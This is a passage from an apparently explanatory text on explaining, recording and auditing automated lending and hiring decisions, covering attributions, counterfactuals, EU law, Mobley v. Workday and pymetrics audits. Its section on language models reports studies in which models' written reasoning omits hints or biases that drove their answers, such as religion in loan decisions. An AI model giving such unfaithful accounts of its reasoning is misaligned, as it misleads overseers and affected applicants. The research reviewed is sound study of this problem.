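The two contributions add up to 0.40, the difference between this applicant's risk of 0.60 and the average of 0.20. This property, called completeness, makes the result look like a full account of the decision. A developer could see that postcode contributes more than income, which is a reason to test whether postcode acts as a proxy for race. With 20 inputs there are more than a million sets to evaluate, so software usually estimates the contributions.

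### What attributions fail to show

The 0.15 for income only compares the applicant with other applicants, so it doesn't measure how much a higher income would reduce her risk. For example, if income is a model's only input, its Shapley value is her predicted risk minus the average predicted risk. If the two are equal, the value is zero, even if a small pay rise would halve her risk.

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a general result of this kind about using attributions to judge whether raising an input slightly would raise or lower the prediction. The theorem covers attribution methods that are complete and that treat an input separately when the model does so. These include SHAP, a widely used method based on Shapley values, and Integrated Gradients, which adds up the model's sensitivity along a path from a baseline case to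 the applicant. If someone guesses by coin flip, their success rate on models where the prediction would rise and their success rate on models where it would fall add up to 100%. For models as flexible as neural networks, no method covered by the theorem can guarantee a higher total.

The proof works because these methods also depend on how the model treats people unlike the applicant. One can therefore change how the model treats people very different from her until the attribution takes any chosen value, without changing how it treats her and people like her.

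The theorem does not apply to simple linear models, and it considers the worst possible models, so those trained on real data may behave better. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore ran experiments on eight standard datasets, training ten neural networks on each and varying single inputs by up to 10% of their range. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing at identifying which direction of change would raise the prediction and whether the input mattered locally. Simpler methods, which look only at the model's behaviour near the case in question, did better on simple tables of data, but no method did much better than guessing on images. The researchers recommend querying the model directly. For example, a lender that wants to know whether more income would help an applicant can rerun the model with higher incomes.

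Different attribution methods can also produce conflicting explanations of the same prediction. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly used such methods, and 21 of them had often encountered these conflicts. One interviewee had seen bankruptcy count against a loan applicant in one explanation and in the applicant's favour in another.

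Krishna and colleagues compared six explanation methods. On a neural network trained on COMPAS data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the inputs in partly opposite orders for several defendants. The methods agreed somewhat more on which five inputs mattered most, but with only seven inputs, any two such lists must share at least three. The methods generally disagreed more on a German dataset of 1,000 loan applicants with 20 inputs. When the researchers showed people pairs of conflicting explanations, in 86% of the answers people either chose between them arbitrarily, such as by favouring a particular method, or had no way to choose.

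Two explanation methods can disagree without either being faulty, because they measure different things. One may measure the effect of a tiny change in an input, and another the difference from an average applicant. A lender therefore has to decide what it wants to know before it picks a method, and should record the choice before seeing the results. An explanation can make a biased model look harmless, so the lender still needs to compare outcomes between groups.

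### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have led to a different decision: "Had your income been €2,400 a month instead of €2,000, we would have approved the loan." Software finds it by searching for inputs similar to the applicant's that fall on the other side of the decision threshold. An applicant can understand the explanation without knowing how the model works, and it seems to show her what she could change.

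The advice can still mislead her, because it holds only if nothing else changes. Suppose the model estimates her risk at 12% and the lender's limit is 10%. Each extra €100 of monthly income lowers the estimate by half a percentage point, so €400 would be enough. She finds a new job that pays €400 more. But the model also subtracts 0.8 points for each year in the current job, and she had spent four years in her old one. Her new estimate is 12 − 2 + 3.2 = 13.2%, higher than before.

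A decision usually has many possible counterfactuals. Paying off €2,000 of debt might also have been enough. To decide whether that is a smaller change than earning €400 more a month, someone has to put both on a common scale, and their choice of scale affects which advice the applicant receives. Some counterfactuals are useless to her, such as being five years older. Others would get her approved without making her more likely to repay. For example, if the model favours applicants with savings accounts because past borrowers who had them repaid more often, she could get approved by opening an empty account, but the account might not count in the next version of the model.

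Before advising an applicant, a lender should restrict the search to things people can change and rerun the model with the likely side effects included. It should then offer her more than one option and tell her how long the result will hold, since it may change the model or the limit while she is saving.

### Whether explanations improve decisions

Loan officers, doctors and officials get explanations partly to help them catch a model's mistakes, but in experiments the explanations often fail to help. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reviews a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were 82.5% accurate alone, 87.7% with an AI prediction, and 88.5% with the prediction and a map of the image regions that influenced it. The gain from adding the map was not statistically significant.

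Explanations can make people more likely to accept wrong predictions. In *Explainable AI Enhances Glaucoma Referrals* (2024), the AI models were right in 80% of cases. Participants agreed with 77% of the wrong predictions when they saw only the prediction, and with 92% when they also saw which inputs mattered most.

Two experiments also found no benefit from explanations. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants were correct about 34% of the time when the AI was wrong, both before and after they saw its explanation. When the AI was right, their accuracy fell from 65% to 62% after they saw the explanation. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), 24 of the 80 participants who saw only the AI's prediction were more accurate than the AI. The rate was similar with neutral explanations and lower with explanations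 designed to persuade.

*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* reports that the average accuracy of 76 dermatologists rose from 79.9% with AI predictions alone to 82.7% with explanations as well. Accuracy improved for 34 of the doctors, fell for 20 and stayed the same for 22.

*Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalyzes two earlier experiments and suggests why results differ. Explanations reliably helped people detect deceptive writing but did little to help people judge whether a text was positive or negative. In the second task, the explanations contained little useful information that people did not already have. Similarly, a loan officer who can see that an applicant's income is low learns nothing from an explanation that lists low income, but she might learn something from one showing that the model relied on a debt she knows the applicant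 has repaid.

An explanation can also address the mistake a person is likely to make. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) tested explanations that compare the AI's choice with the one the user would probably have made. These improved people's own skill at the task more than ordinary explanations did, but people still relied too much on the AI. A lender should therefore test an explanation on its own staff, using cases where it knows the model is wrong, and count how many of the errors they catch.

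### How explanations can reveal personal data

In a membership inference attack, an attacker uses a model's outputs or explanations to find out whether a particular person's record was in its training data. If a lender trained a model only on customers who had restructured their debts, a successful attack would reveal that the person had been in financial trouble.

*On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations* (Shokri, Strobel and Zick, 2019) describes one way an explanation can reveal whether a person's data was used to train a model. Training tends to push a model's decision boundary away from the examples it learns from. For a person far from the boundary, small changes in the inputs hardly affect the output, so an explanation that measures those effects gives similar, low values for every input. Near the boundary, the values vary more. An attacker can therefore guess that people with low-variance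 explanations were in the training data. However, the researchers found no link between variance and membership in tests on artificial data with few inputs.

*SoK* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2026) reviews 25 attack studies and shows how much the risk varies. On HELOC, a dataset about home equity loans, one attack used the distance between a person's record and a counterfactual to identify 5.13% of the people in the training data, while wrongly naming 1% of those outside it. With 1,000 people in each group, the attacker would name about 61 people, about 51 of them correctly. On other datasets, several versions of the same attack did little better than chance.

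Explanations based on similar past cases are much riskier, because they display training records directly. Shokri and colleagues reconstructed almost all the training data in some tests. People from minority groups were at high risk, since unusual records have more influence on a model and appear in explanations more often.

An explanation can also reveal private details about the applicant it describes. Oksuz and colleagues discuss an attack in which the attacker uses their own applications to learn how inputs relate to Shapley values. The attacker can then estimate another customer's private details from that customer's Shapley values, even if the model memorised nothing. Leaving a sensitive attribute out of the explanation may not protect it, because proxies for it remain.

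Less detailed explanations reduce the privacy risk but may be less useful. In tests by Shokri and colleagues, methods that query the model on many altered inputs leaked less information, but those inputs may not resemble any real person, which can make the explanation less accurate. *Privacy Risks and Preservation Methods in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) likewise finds that better explanations can leak more. The loss of usefulness from protecting privacy may sometimes be small. In one study that Oksuz and colleagues cover, protective measures cut leakage by 46.5% to 95% and reduced usefulness by at most 3.3% on average.

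No single defence works against every attack. A lender can limit how many explanations one person can request, send each applicant a few reasons for the decision in their case, and give the detailed attributions only to auditors who have agreed to keep them confidential.

### When a language model explains itself

A language model can write out its reasoning, called a chain of thought, before it answers. This text may not describe what caused the answer, even though it reads like an explanation. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) distinguishes incomplete explanations, which leave out factors that influenced the answer, from unsound ones, which cite factors that did not.

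Researchers often test for omissions by adding a hint to a multiple-choice question, such as a remark that a professor favours answer C. If the model switches to C, they check whether its reasoning mentions the hint. In a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues, the hint appeared in the reasoning in 25% of such cases for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) applied the test to 12 models that anyone can download and found rates from 39.7% to 89.9%. A keyword count found acknowledgements of the hint about 87.5% of the time in the models' reasoning but only 28.6% in their final answers, so an official who sees only the answer would miss most of them.

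The exact rates depend on how they are measured. Young reports that three ways of classifying the same cases gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint, so a search for mentions may understate faithfulness.

Evidence from loan decisions avoids some of these problems because it concerns facts that could plausibly appear in an application. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on hiring, loans and university admissions in *Biases in the Blind Spot*. Their software made two versions of each application that differed in one factor. It flagged the factor if it had a statistically significant effect on decisions and the models cited it in no more than 30% of the cases where the decision flipped.

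Across 2,500 artificial loan applications, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants with a minority religion 3.7 percentage points more often. When adding or removing the religion changed the decision, the model cited religion only 12.4% of the time. In one pair of applications with identical finances, its reasoning treated the debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable problem when it refused the loan, and as outweighed by good credit when it approved it. A loan officer who read only one of these explanations would have found nothing odd about it.

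The effects were small, and a third of the detected biases had margins of error that included zero. The models' explanations also included many of the other factors that affected their decisions. Yet the experiment shows why an employer or lender cannot check for discrimination just by reading the reasons a model gives.

A model's explanations of its own outputs can still be useful. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that they generally help people or other models predict what the model will do in related cases. About 7% of the explanations from leading models were highly misleading, compared with 15% of those from two small models. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that reasoning is more likely to be faithful when solving the problem requires it, as in a long calculation. A yes-or-no decision on a short loan application may require very little reasoning,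 so the reasoning a model gives for it may be less likely to be faithful.

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) counts an explanation as faithful only if its steps are relevant to the answer, the answer depends on those steps, and the explanation is complete and sound.

Interpretability researchers also try to bypass the model's own account by examining its internal activity. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested three tools that translate this activity into descriptions or lists of concepts. An AI agent had to predict whether an edit to a prompt would change a model's behaviour. The tools did not improve its predictions, although similar tools had helped in earlier tests on models trained to hide something.

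The tools usually showed both the relevant concept and the behaviour, but rarely showed that one caused the other. One tool's output included the causal link for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour. The study left out methods that alter a model's internal activity, and these might do better. For now, tools like these can suggest what a model is representing, but a lender cannot rely on them to show why a loan was refused.

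Direct experiments were more informative. Google's Gemma-3-27B gave the wrong range for a short piece of code in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed two variables from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". A full investigation of this kind cost one or two dollars. A lender can run the same kind of experiment with paired applications, testing each version many times because the model's answers vary.

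### The right to an explanation

The leading European ruling on explanations is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her as a poor risk. The agency later gave her information suggesting that her credit was very good, and added that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting".

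The CJEU held that the GDPR gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how such a system works and of the result. However complex the system is, the organisation must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied" in a way that lets the person understand which of her data it used and how. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step is concise and intelligible enough to meet this standard. *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the court's press release on the case, notes that it could be appropriate to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation.

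Some post-hoc methods might not satisfy the words "actually applied". The court did not discuss these methods, but a rule that imitates a model's decisions using different inputs, as in Rudin's example, does not describe what the lender actually did.

The agency had also argued that a trade secret limited what it must disclose. This concern has some basis. Oksuz and colleagues describe an attack that used counterfactuals from 1,000 queries to build a copy whose outputs matched the original model's about 93% of the time. But one applicant's explanation reveals far less. The court ruled that a country cannot exclude the right in every case involving a trade secret. The organisation must show the disputed information to a regulator or court, which weighs the interests on both sides.

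This right applies to decisions based solely on automated processing. *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, by the law firm Arthur Cox, explains that the court decided in its earlier SCHUFA judgment that a credit score can itself count as such a decision if another company "draws strongly" on it. A credit agency therefore cannot avoid the duty by leaving the final decision to its client.

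Article 86 of the AI Act applies to some decisions that fall outside the GDPR right. It covers most kinds of high-risk system, including those for credit scoring, and applies when a deployer bases a decision on the system's output, even if a human makes the final choice. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. The article applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right.

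Neither law supplies a template. For the applicant with a 12% risk, a lender might write:

*We refused your application because our model estimated a 12% chance that you would not repay, and our limit is 10%. The model used your income (€2,000 a month), your existing debt (€6,000), your four years in your current job and your payment record from the credit bureau. If your debt had been €4,000 and everything else the same, the estimate would have been 10% and we would have approved the loan. No member of staff reviewed this decision. You can correct any of these facts, give us your view, or ask a person to reconsider by replying to this letter.*

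This letter would probably be enough, provided it is true. To write it, the lender must be able to rerun the version of the model it used that day, which depends on how well it documented the model. The letter must also cover the rest of the pipeline. If a fixed eligibility rule caused the refusal, the lender has to name that rule, because otherwise the applicant could pay off €2,000 of debt and be refused again for the same reason.

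## Keeping records and naming who answers

A lender can explain why it refused a loan last March only if it can reconstruct what its pipeline did at the time. People often call a pipeline "accountable" once this is possible, but the word also commonly means that someone must justify the decision, or that someone must bear the consequences if it was wrong.

These can come apart. Earnest, the student lender, settled while denying the allegations, so it bore a cost without conceding a fault.

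### Tracing, justifying and paying

Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022) argue in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* that tracing is necessary for accountability but not enough. They draw on the political scientist Mark Bovens, who defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a "forum", such as a regulator, court or oversight committee. The actor has an enforceable duty to explain and justify its conduct to the forum, which can question, judge and sometimes punish the actor.

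Setting up accountability means deciding who is accountable, for what, to whom and under which circumstances. A lender might decide that its head of consumer credit answers to the applicant and the regulator for wrongful refusals whenever an applicant disputes a decision or a fairness test fails.

Bearing the consequences is closer to liability than to accountability. Cooper and colleagues distinguish accountable parties, who step forward to answer for a harm, from liable ones, who compensate the victims. The same party is often both, but strict liability makes a party pay even if nobody proves it did anything wrong. Cooper and colleagues favour strict liability for harms with many contributors, because the cost then falls on whoever is best placed to prevent them rather than on the victims.

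Strict liability would be hard to apply to refused loans. In the earlier worked example, the model refuses 1,240 of 2,000 applicants, and 160 of those refused would have repaid. The lender cannot tell which 160, so it would not know whom to compensate.

### Four barriers

In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described four barriers to accountability for computer systems. Her 2022 paper with Cooper and others applies them to machine learning.

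One difficulty is the "many hands" problem, in which responsibility is hard to trace because many people contribute to a system. In a pipeline, some people define the task, others choose and train the model, and others monitor it, often using components from outside companies. Suppose a lender starts refusing recent immigrants more often. The credit bureau leaves out foreign credit histories, the data team recorded a missing history as zero, and the credit committee tightened the approval limit. Each can say its own step was reasonable. Cooper and colleagues think this problem can be solved, and recommend auditing each stage instead of only the finished system.

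Another barrier is the habit of treating errors as "bugs" that nobody could have avoided. Machine learning makes this excuse more plausible because every statistical model makes some mistakes. Cooper and colleagues imagine a skin cancer detector with an expected accuracy of 94%. Its developers can dismiss any missed cancer as part of the expected 6%. If accuracy falls well below 94%, they can call the drop a bug, even if negligence caused it. A lender can weaken the excuse by recording the error rate it expects and naming someone who must investigate if the actual rate is higher.

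People also blame the computer, as when a loan officer tells an applicant that "the system" refused her. Nissenbaum compares this to blaming a bullet for a shooting. Cooper and colleagues say that Northpointe, the maker of COMPAS, blamed the mathematical conflict between fairness measures for its tool's unequal error rates. The conflict is real, but people still chose to use the tool. Developers can also blame randomness. Forde and colleagues found that changing the order in which a tumour detection model received its training examples could have a surprising effect on its performance, but a developer still chooses which version to release. Sometimes a company blames the user instead, so a loan officer with two minutes for each file could have to answer for a score she had no time to question.

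The fourth barrier is ownership without liability. Software companies claim strong property rights over their products while disclaiming responsibility in their terms of service. A credit scoring company might call its model a trade secret, refuse to let outsiders examine it, and make the lender responsible for every decision. The lender would then have to justify decisions based on a model it cannot inspect.

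Cooper and colleagues cite fairness research as proof that people can lower these barriers. Researchers in that field treated unequal error rates as faults to correct, rather than dismissing them as unavoidable. The practitioner interviews described earlier suggest that most development teams have yet to make this change.

### Six records

Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed datasheets for datasets in 2018, and Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards the following year. Both are short documents with standard headings. A lender also needs to record how it processes data, what it decides in each case, what it changes in the system, and who approved each version.

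| Record | What the lender writes down |
|---|---|
| Datasheet | Where the data came from, whom it covers, what is missing, how "default" was defined, and what the data should not be used for |
| Record of transformations | Every step that removed, corrected or filled in data, with the code and the number of records affected |
| Model card | The model's purpose, inputs and known limits, and its test results for each group |
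| Decision log | For each applicant: the data as received and after cleaning, the model version, score, threshold, any eligibility rule applied, any change by staff, and the reasons sent |
| Change log | What changed in the pipeline, when and why |
| Named approver | Who approved each version, on what evidence, and with what power to withdraw it |

The approver should be a person and not a committee, since a committee can bring back the problem of many hands.

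A decision log is also a large store of personal data, so the lender has to restrict access and set a date for deletion. If it deletes entries too early, it may be unable to answer a complaint or defend a lawsuit.

### Tracing one refusal backwards

The applicant in the previous section had an estimated risk of 12%, above the lender's limit of 10%. The letter gave her income as €2,000 a month. She replies that she earns €2,500. The corrected figure lowers her estimated risk to 9.5%, and the lender approves the loan. She then asks where the wrong figure came from.

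The decision log shows that version 4 of the pipeline handled her application, and that her income was blank when the application arrived and €2,000 after cleaning. Without the log, the lender would have only its own letter and might assume she had mistyped the figure.

According to the change log, version 4 had gone live six weeks earlier. Until then, staff had phoned applicants who left the box empty. If nobody had recorded the change, an investigator could have wasted days examining a later version that no longer had the fault.

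The record of transformations contains the new rule, which replaces a blank income with the median for all applicants, and shows that the rule has affected 600 applications. Without this record, the investigator would know that the software had filled in the applicant's income with a figure she never gave, but not how it produced that figure or how many applications it had changed this way.

The model card lists an overall accuracy of 86% but no separate result for people with missing incomes, so the lender had never checked how well the model worked for them. Without the card, nobody could tell whether the lender had missed the problem or had found it and used the model anyway.

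The datasheet shows why the box was blank. The form has a field for monthly salary, and in past data income was missing for 3% of employees but 20% of self-employed people. Without the datasheet, each complaint might look like an isolated mistake.

Finally, the approval record names the head of consumer credit, who agreed to end the telephone calls after seeing only the overall accuracy. The inquiry can now ask her to justify that choice, and she has the power to reverse it. Without a name on file, the inquiry would have found the cause but nobody with a duty to act on it.

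The decision log is the hardest of the six to replace. Staff can partly rewrite a datasheet from the surviving data, but they cannot recover the inputs and score for a particular day if nobody saved them. The log also lets the lender find everyone else it refused on the basis of an invented income. Such a search would have been difficult at Earnest, whose underwriters had no set practice for recording exceptions.

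### What developers disclose in practice

A lender that builds on someone else's model depends on the developer's records as well as its own. In a 2024 study of 32,111 model cards from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, Liang and colleagues found that developers filled in the training section most consistently and the sections on evaluation, limitations and environmental impact least. A lender would most need the evaluation and limitations sections to decide whether a model suits its applicants.

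*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 large companies that make foundation models, which are general-purpose models on which others build products. It used 100 yes-or-no indicators of what the companies disclose. The average score was 41, compared with 58 in 2024 and 37 in 2023. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Meta's score fell by 29 points in a year and Mistral's by 37.

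Companies disclosed least about their data. They earned 15% of the available points for describing its properties, such as size and languages, and 31% for saying how they acquired it, compared with 69% for their policies on acceptable use. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its performance tests. If a model was trained on the test questions, a good score is weak evidence of how it will handle new applicants.

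Some of the fall since 2024 comes from changes to the index. Only nine of the 100 indicators stayed the same, and several became stricter. For example, a company no longer earns a point for saying that its model is capable of "text generation". Companies also cooperated less. According to the index's official summary, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 30% of those contacted agreed to submit reports, down from 74%. Some companies also withdrew information. In 2024, AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power and energy it used for training, but it did not do so in 2025.

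The differences between companies are better evidence than the trend, because in 2025 all of them were scored on the same indicators. IBM earned all 34 points for disclosing the resources behind its model, including data and computing power, while Mistral and Midjourney earned none. Wan and colleagues conclude that secrecy is largely a company's own choice, although copyright lawsuits give developers a reason to hide their training data. The scores describe models that were current in May 2025, and newer ones have since replaced many of them. They also measure only disclosure, so a company with a poor model could still score well.

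### When a supplier discloses little

A deployer has the most influence before it signs a contract. It can ask for test results by group, a list of the data sources, and advance notice of updates. It can also ask for a record of how the system scored each applicant and the right to stay on a fixed version while it tests the next one. The three highest scorers in the index, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to businesses, so a lender that is refused this information may be able to get it from another vendor.

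If the supplier still says little, the lender can keep its own records. For each use of the model, it can save the exact input and output, the date, the model version and settings, and what staff did next. It can write its own model card that lists what the supplier would not disclose. It can also test the model on old, unpublished applications, which the supplier is unlikely to have used in training, and audit the results for each group.

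The lender can also limit what the model does. It might use a poorly documented model to copy figures from payslips, which staff can check against the originals, but not to score applicants. If the lender cannot get enough information to justify a refusal, it should not let the model refuse anyone.

### Mobley v. Workday

A federal court in California is considering who answers when one company supplies hiring software and another uses it. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with a disability, says he applied for more than 100 jobs with companies that used Workday's screening platform and was rejected every time, often within minutes. In February 2023 he sued Workday but none of the employers.

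American employment discrimination law is aimed mainly at employers, so Mobley had to show why it covers a software supplier. In January 2024 the court rejected his argument that Workday was an employment agency, and he then added other arguments, according to the legal blog Law and the Workplace (2024). That July, Judge Rita Lin ruled that he had not sufficiently alleged that Workday finds workers for employers, according to JD Supra's *OFCCP Week In Review* (2024).

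However, she let him proceed on the theory that Workday acts as the employers' agent. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the main federal statute on job discrimination, counts "any agent" of an employer as an employer. Lin found it plausible that employers had handed Workday's software part of their traditional role, that of rejecting candidates or advancing them to interview. She dismissed the intentional discrimination claims but kept the disparate impact claims. At that stage a judge decides only whether the claims would be valid if the alleged facts were true.

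One objection is that an agent normally works under the control of the party it acts for, but an employer cannot see how Workday's software reaches its recommendations. In *Algorithm as Agent*, a Stanford Law Review essay supporting Mobley's theory, Chang replies that employers keep the right of control even if they rarely use it. They can change the settings, switch features off, audit the results, overrule a recommendation or end the contract. Chang would exempt a supplier that stores applications without scoring them. If courts accept Chang's argument about control, employers may also find it harder to claim that they could do nothing about a biased score.

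Federal policy has moved against such claims. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission removed its guidance on AI in hiring in January 2025, and an executive order that April directed agencies to give disparate impact cases low priority. Workday argues that job applicants' right to bring disparate impact claims over age depended on courts deferring to the agency's reading of the law, and that the Supreme Court ended such deference in 2024. Chang answers that the agent theory avoids this weakness because it rests on the text of Title VII and long-standing common law.

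In May 2025 the US District Court for the Northern District of California (2025) provisionally allowed applicants over forty to join the age claim against Workday as a group, and noted that the company could later ask it to reverse the decision. Workday had disclosed that its software processed about 1.1 billion applications in the relevant period.

To belong to the group, a person must have been "scored, sorted, ranked, or screened" by Workday's AI features, and applicants usually have no record of this. The US District Court for the Northern District of California (2025) therefore arranged for an outside administrator to check the employers each person named against a list of those that had used the features since September 2020. Applicants had to type the employers' names because the court recognised that publishing Workday's customer list could harm the company. The check can show that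 an employer used a feature, but not that the feature scored a particular person.

In June 2026 Lin mostly refused to dismiss claims added later to the case, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). One of them alleges that the software uses gaps in employment as a proxy for disability. Workday says the claims are false and that its tools consider only job qualifications and do not make hiring decisions.

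Workday has since used the shortage of records in its defence. On 10 November 2026 it asked the court to break up the age group, which more than 15,000 people have joined, and to refuse group status for the race, sex, age and disability claims. In the filings, described in Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday argues that for most of the 15,000 "there is no evidence" that its AI features scored them. It also says the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data they obtained does not include it.

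Workday also notes that applicants reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. A rejection alone therefore does not prove that the software was involved. Because most applications for any job end in rejection or silence, the matching outcomes do not show that the software was fair either. A better test would compare how often older and younger applicants advanced at employers with and without the feature, which requires the missing age data.

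The court has not decided whether the software discriminated or whether Workday was the employers' agent. Lin will hear both of Workday's requests on 9 March 2027.

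## Auditing the outcomes for each group

A company should compare outcomes between groups before someone sues it, as Mobley sued Workday. It can do this in an audit, a documented examination of a system against stated criteria. For a hiring tool or a lending model, the most important part is often a simple count of how many people in each group pass.

### How to carry out an audit

*Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) describes a procedure for companies that audit their own systems before launch. The auditors begin by asking what the system is for and whom it might harm. They find out who built each part, interview those people, and list the ways the system could fail. Next they collect the datasheets, model cards and other records, and have the developers write any that are missing. They test the system only after these steps, and then report on it. The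 company may then decide not to launch.

Auditors list possible failures early because the list determines what to test. Raji and colleagues imagine a photo booth that takes a picture when it detects a smile. Even this seemingly low-stakes product may not work for some autistic people, or for people whose culture has different norms about smiling. An average accuracy figure would not reveal these failures, so the auditors have to think of them beforehand.

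In *Pragmatic auditing*, Benbouzid, Plociennik and colleagues (2024) tried a similar procedure on two real projects. One was an almost finished system that recommends settings for a safety component to engineers. The auditors could no longer obtain some of the data and models from its development. The other was the vision software of a robot that helps elderly people with rehabilitation exercises and stops if their faces show pain. That project was at such an early stage that it had few records to examine. Benbouzid and colleagues conclude that auditors should start early and check that the evidence exists before they plan anything else. Two pilots are too few to establish how reliably the procedure finds faults, and neither compared outcomes between groups.

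In the first pilot, the auditors proposed a useful test of human oversight. The system ranks its recommendations, and engineers might choose the top one out of habit. Shuffling the list would help show whether they still chose whichever came first.

An audit of the lender's personal loans should cover every step from the first eligibility rule to the final decision, because a test of the model alone would have missed Earnest's green card rule. It should use the criteria the lender set before launch, such as a gap of at most three percentage points between the approval rates of creditworthy women and men.

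The auditors need access to the decision log, the model and the staff who can overrule its decisions. They should draw the sample themselves or take every application from a fixed period, because a product team choosing the files could leave out a bad month. If they exclude anyone, such as applicants who did not state their sex, they should report how many.

Some audit tests should check whether the lender does what it promises in its own documents. Benbouzid and colleagues call this compliance testing. Other tests should check for problems that nobody wrote down, because the lender's specification may have gaps.

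The audit report should give each difference between groups with its margin of error and the number of people it is based on, and should list what the auditors did not test. Each finding needs a remedy, a deadline and a named person responsible for the remedy. The auditors then repeat the test on people who applied after the remedy took effect. A run of complaints or a move into a new market should prompt another audit before the next one is due.

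### Access and independence

The people with the most access to a system usually work for the company that made it, so they have more to lose than outsiders by reporting a fault. Outsiders often have too little access to explain the faults they find.

| Who does the audit | What they can usually see | What threatens their independence |
|---|---|---|
| The company's own staff | Code, data, records and colleagues, often before launch | The company employs them and can keep the report private |
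| Outsiders whom the company commissions | Whatever the contract allows | The company helps set the questions and often pays |
| Independent researchers with company data | The records the company agrees to share | The company can refuse to share data again |
| Outsiders without the company's cooperation | Only what a customer or applicant can see | Very little |

Without the company's cooperation, an outsider can still submit pairs of invented applications, as in the name experiments described earlier, but cannot count the outcomes for real applicants. An internal audit can examine an unfinished model, before it has harmed anyone. Internal and external audits therefore cannot replace each other, and a company that has passed one kind of audit may fail another, as happened to pymetrics, an American hiring software company.

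### The cooperative audit of pymetrics

pymetrics screens job applicants with online games that measure traits such as willingness to take risks. To build a model for a job, it asks at least 50 of the employer's current staff to play the games, and trains the model to tell them apart from other players. Applicants who play like the staff get a recommendation. The company said that it tested every model against the four-fifths rule and released only those that passed.

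A team from Northeastern University examined this claim in summer 2020. *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, 2021) describes the work as a "cooperative audit", because outsiders did it with access that normally only staff would have. Four of the eight authors worked at pymetrics, although the paper says they did not write or alter the methods or results.

pymetrics paid for the audit through a grant to the university, and paid in full before it saw the findings. The auditors could publish negative results after giving the company 30 days to fix any problems. They read the source code and the files behind seven completed models, one of them with its full data, and did not tell pymetrics in advance which tests they would run.

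The auditors found that the code applied the four-fifths rule correctly and did not use race or sex as inputs. They tried to get a biased model past the tests by manipulating the data about an employer's staff, and failed. The software did not prevent a data scientist from uploading an untested model, but pymetrics required a checklist of more than 100 questions and a review by a second data scientist. They considered this reasonable and concluded that pymetrics had passed.

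The audit covered only the tests that pymetrics ran on a reference group of past players before releasing a model. It did not measure adverse impact among the people who later applied. By agreement, the auditors did not question the choice of the four-fifths rule or examine combined groups such as Black women. They also did not determine whether the games predict good work.

Wilson and colleagues warned that the reference group might not resemble the applicants for a particular job. pymetrics said that it rechecked its models on real applicants and replaced any that failed. The auditors thought this was a sensible safeguard but did not audit it.

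### How pooling can hide a gap

Researchers at pymetrics later published selection rates for real applicants and found no gap that would prompt scrutiny under American employment law. But *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) points out that these rates were only totals across all jobs and employers. An invented example with two jobs shows what such totals can hide.

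| | Group A passes | Group B passes | Lower rate divided by higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job 1 | 100 of 200 (50%) | 30 of 100 (30%) | 0.60 |
| Job 2 | 20 of 100 (20%) | 70 of 200 (35%) | 0.57 |
| Both jobs | 120 of 300 (40%) | 100 of 300 (33.3%) | 0.83 |

Job 1 fails the four-fifths rule because of its effect on group B, and job 2 fails because of its effect on group A. The two jobs pass when their results are combined, but group B's advantage in job 2 doesn't help a member of group B who applied for job 1.

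Pooling can also create a gap that exists in neither job. Suppose the same people apply, but job 1 accepts half of each group and job 2 accepts a fifth of each. Together, the jobs then accept 120 of the 300 applicants from group A and 90 of the 300 from group B. The pooled ratio is 0.75, which fails, although each job accepts both groups at the same rate. Group B does worse overall only because more of its members applied for the more selective job.

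### Four million applications, position by position

Bommasani and colleagues obtained pymetrics's records from December 2018 to December 2022. The records cover about 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people, for 1,746 positions at 156 employers. Under the agreement, pymetrics could have confidential company information removed before publication, but could not veto the findings.

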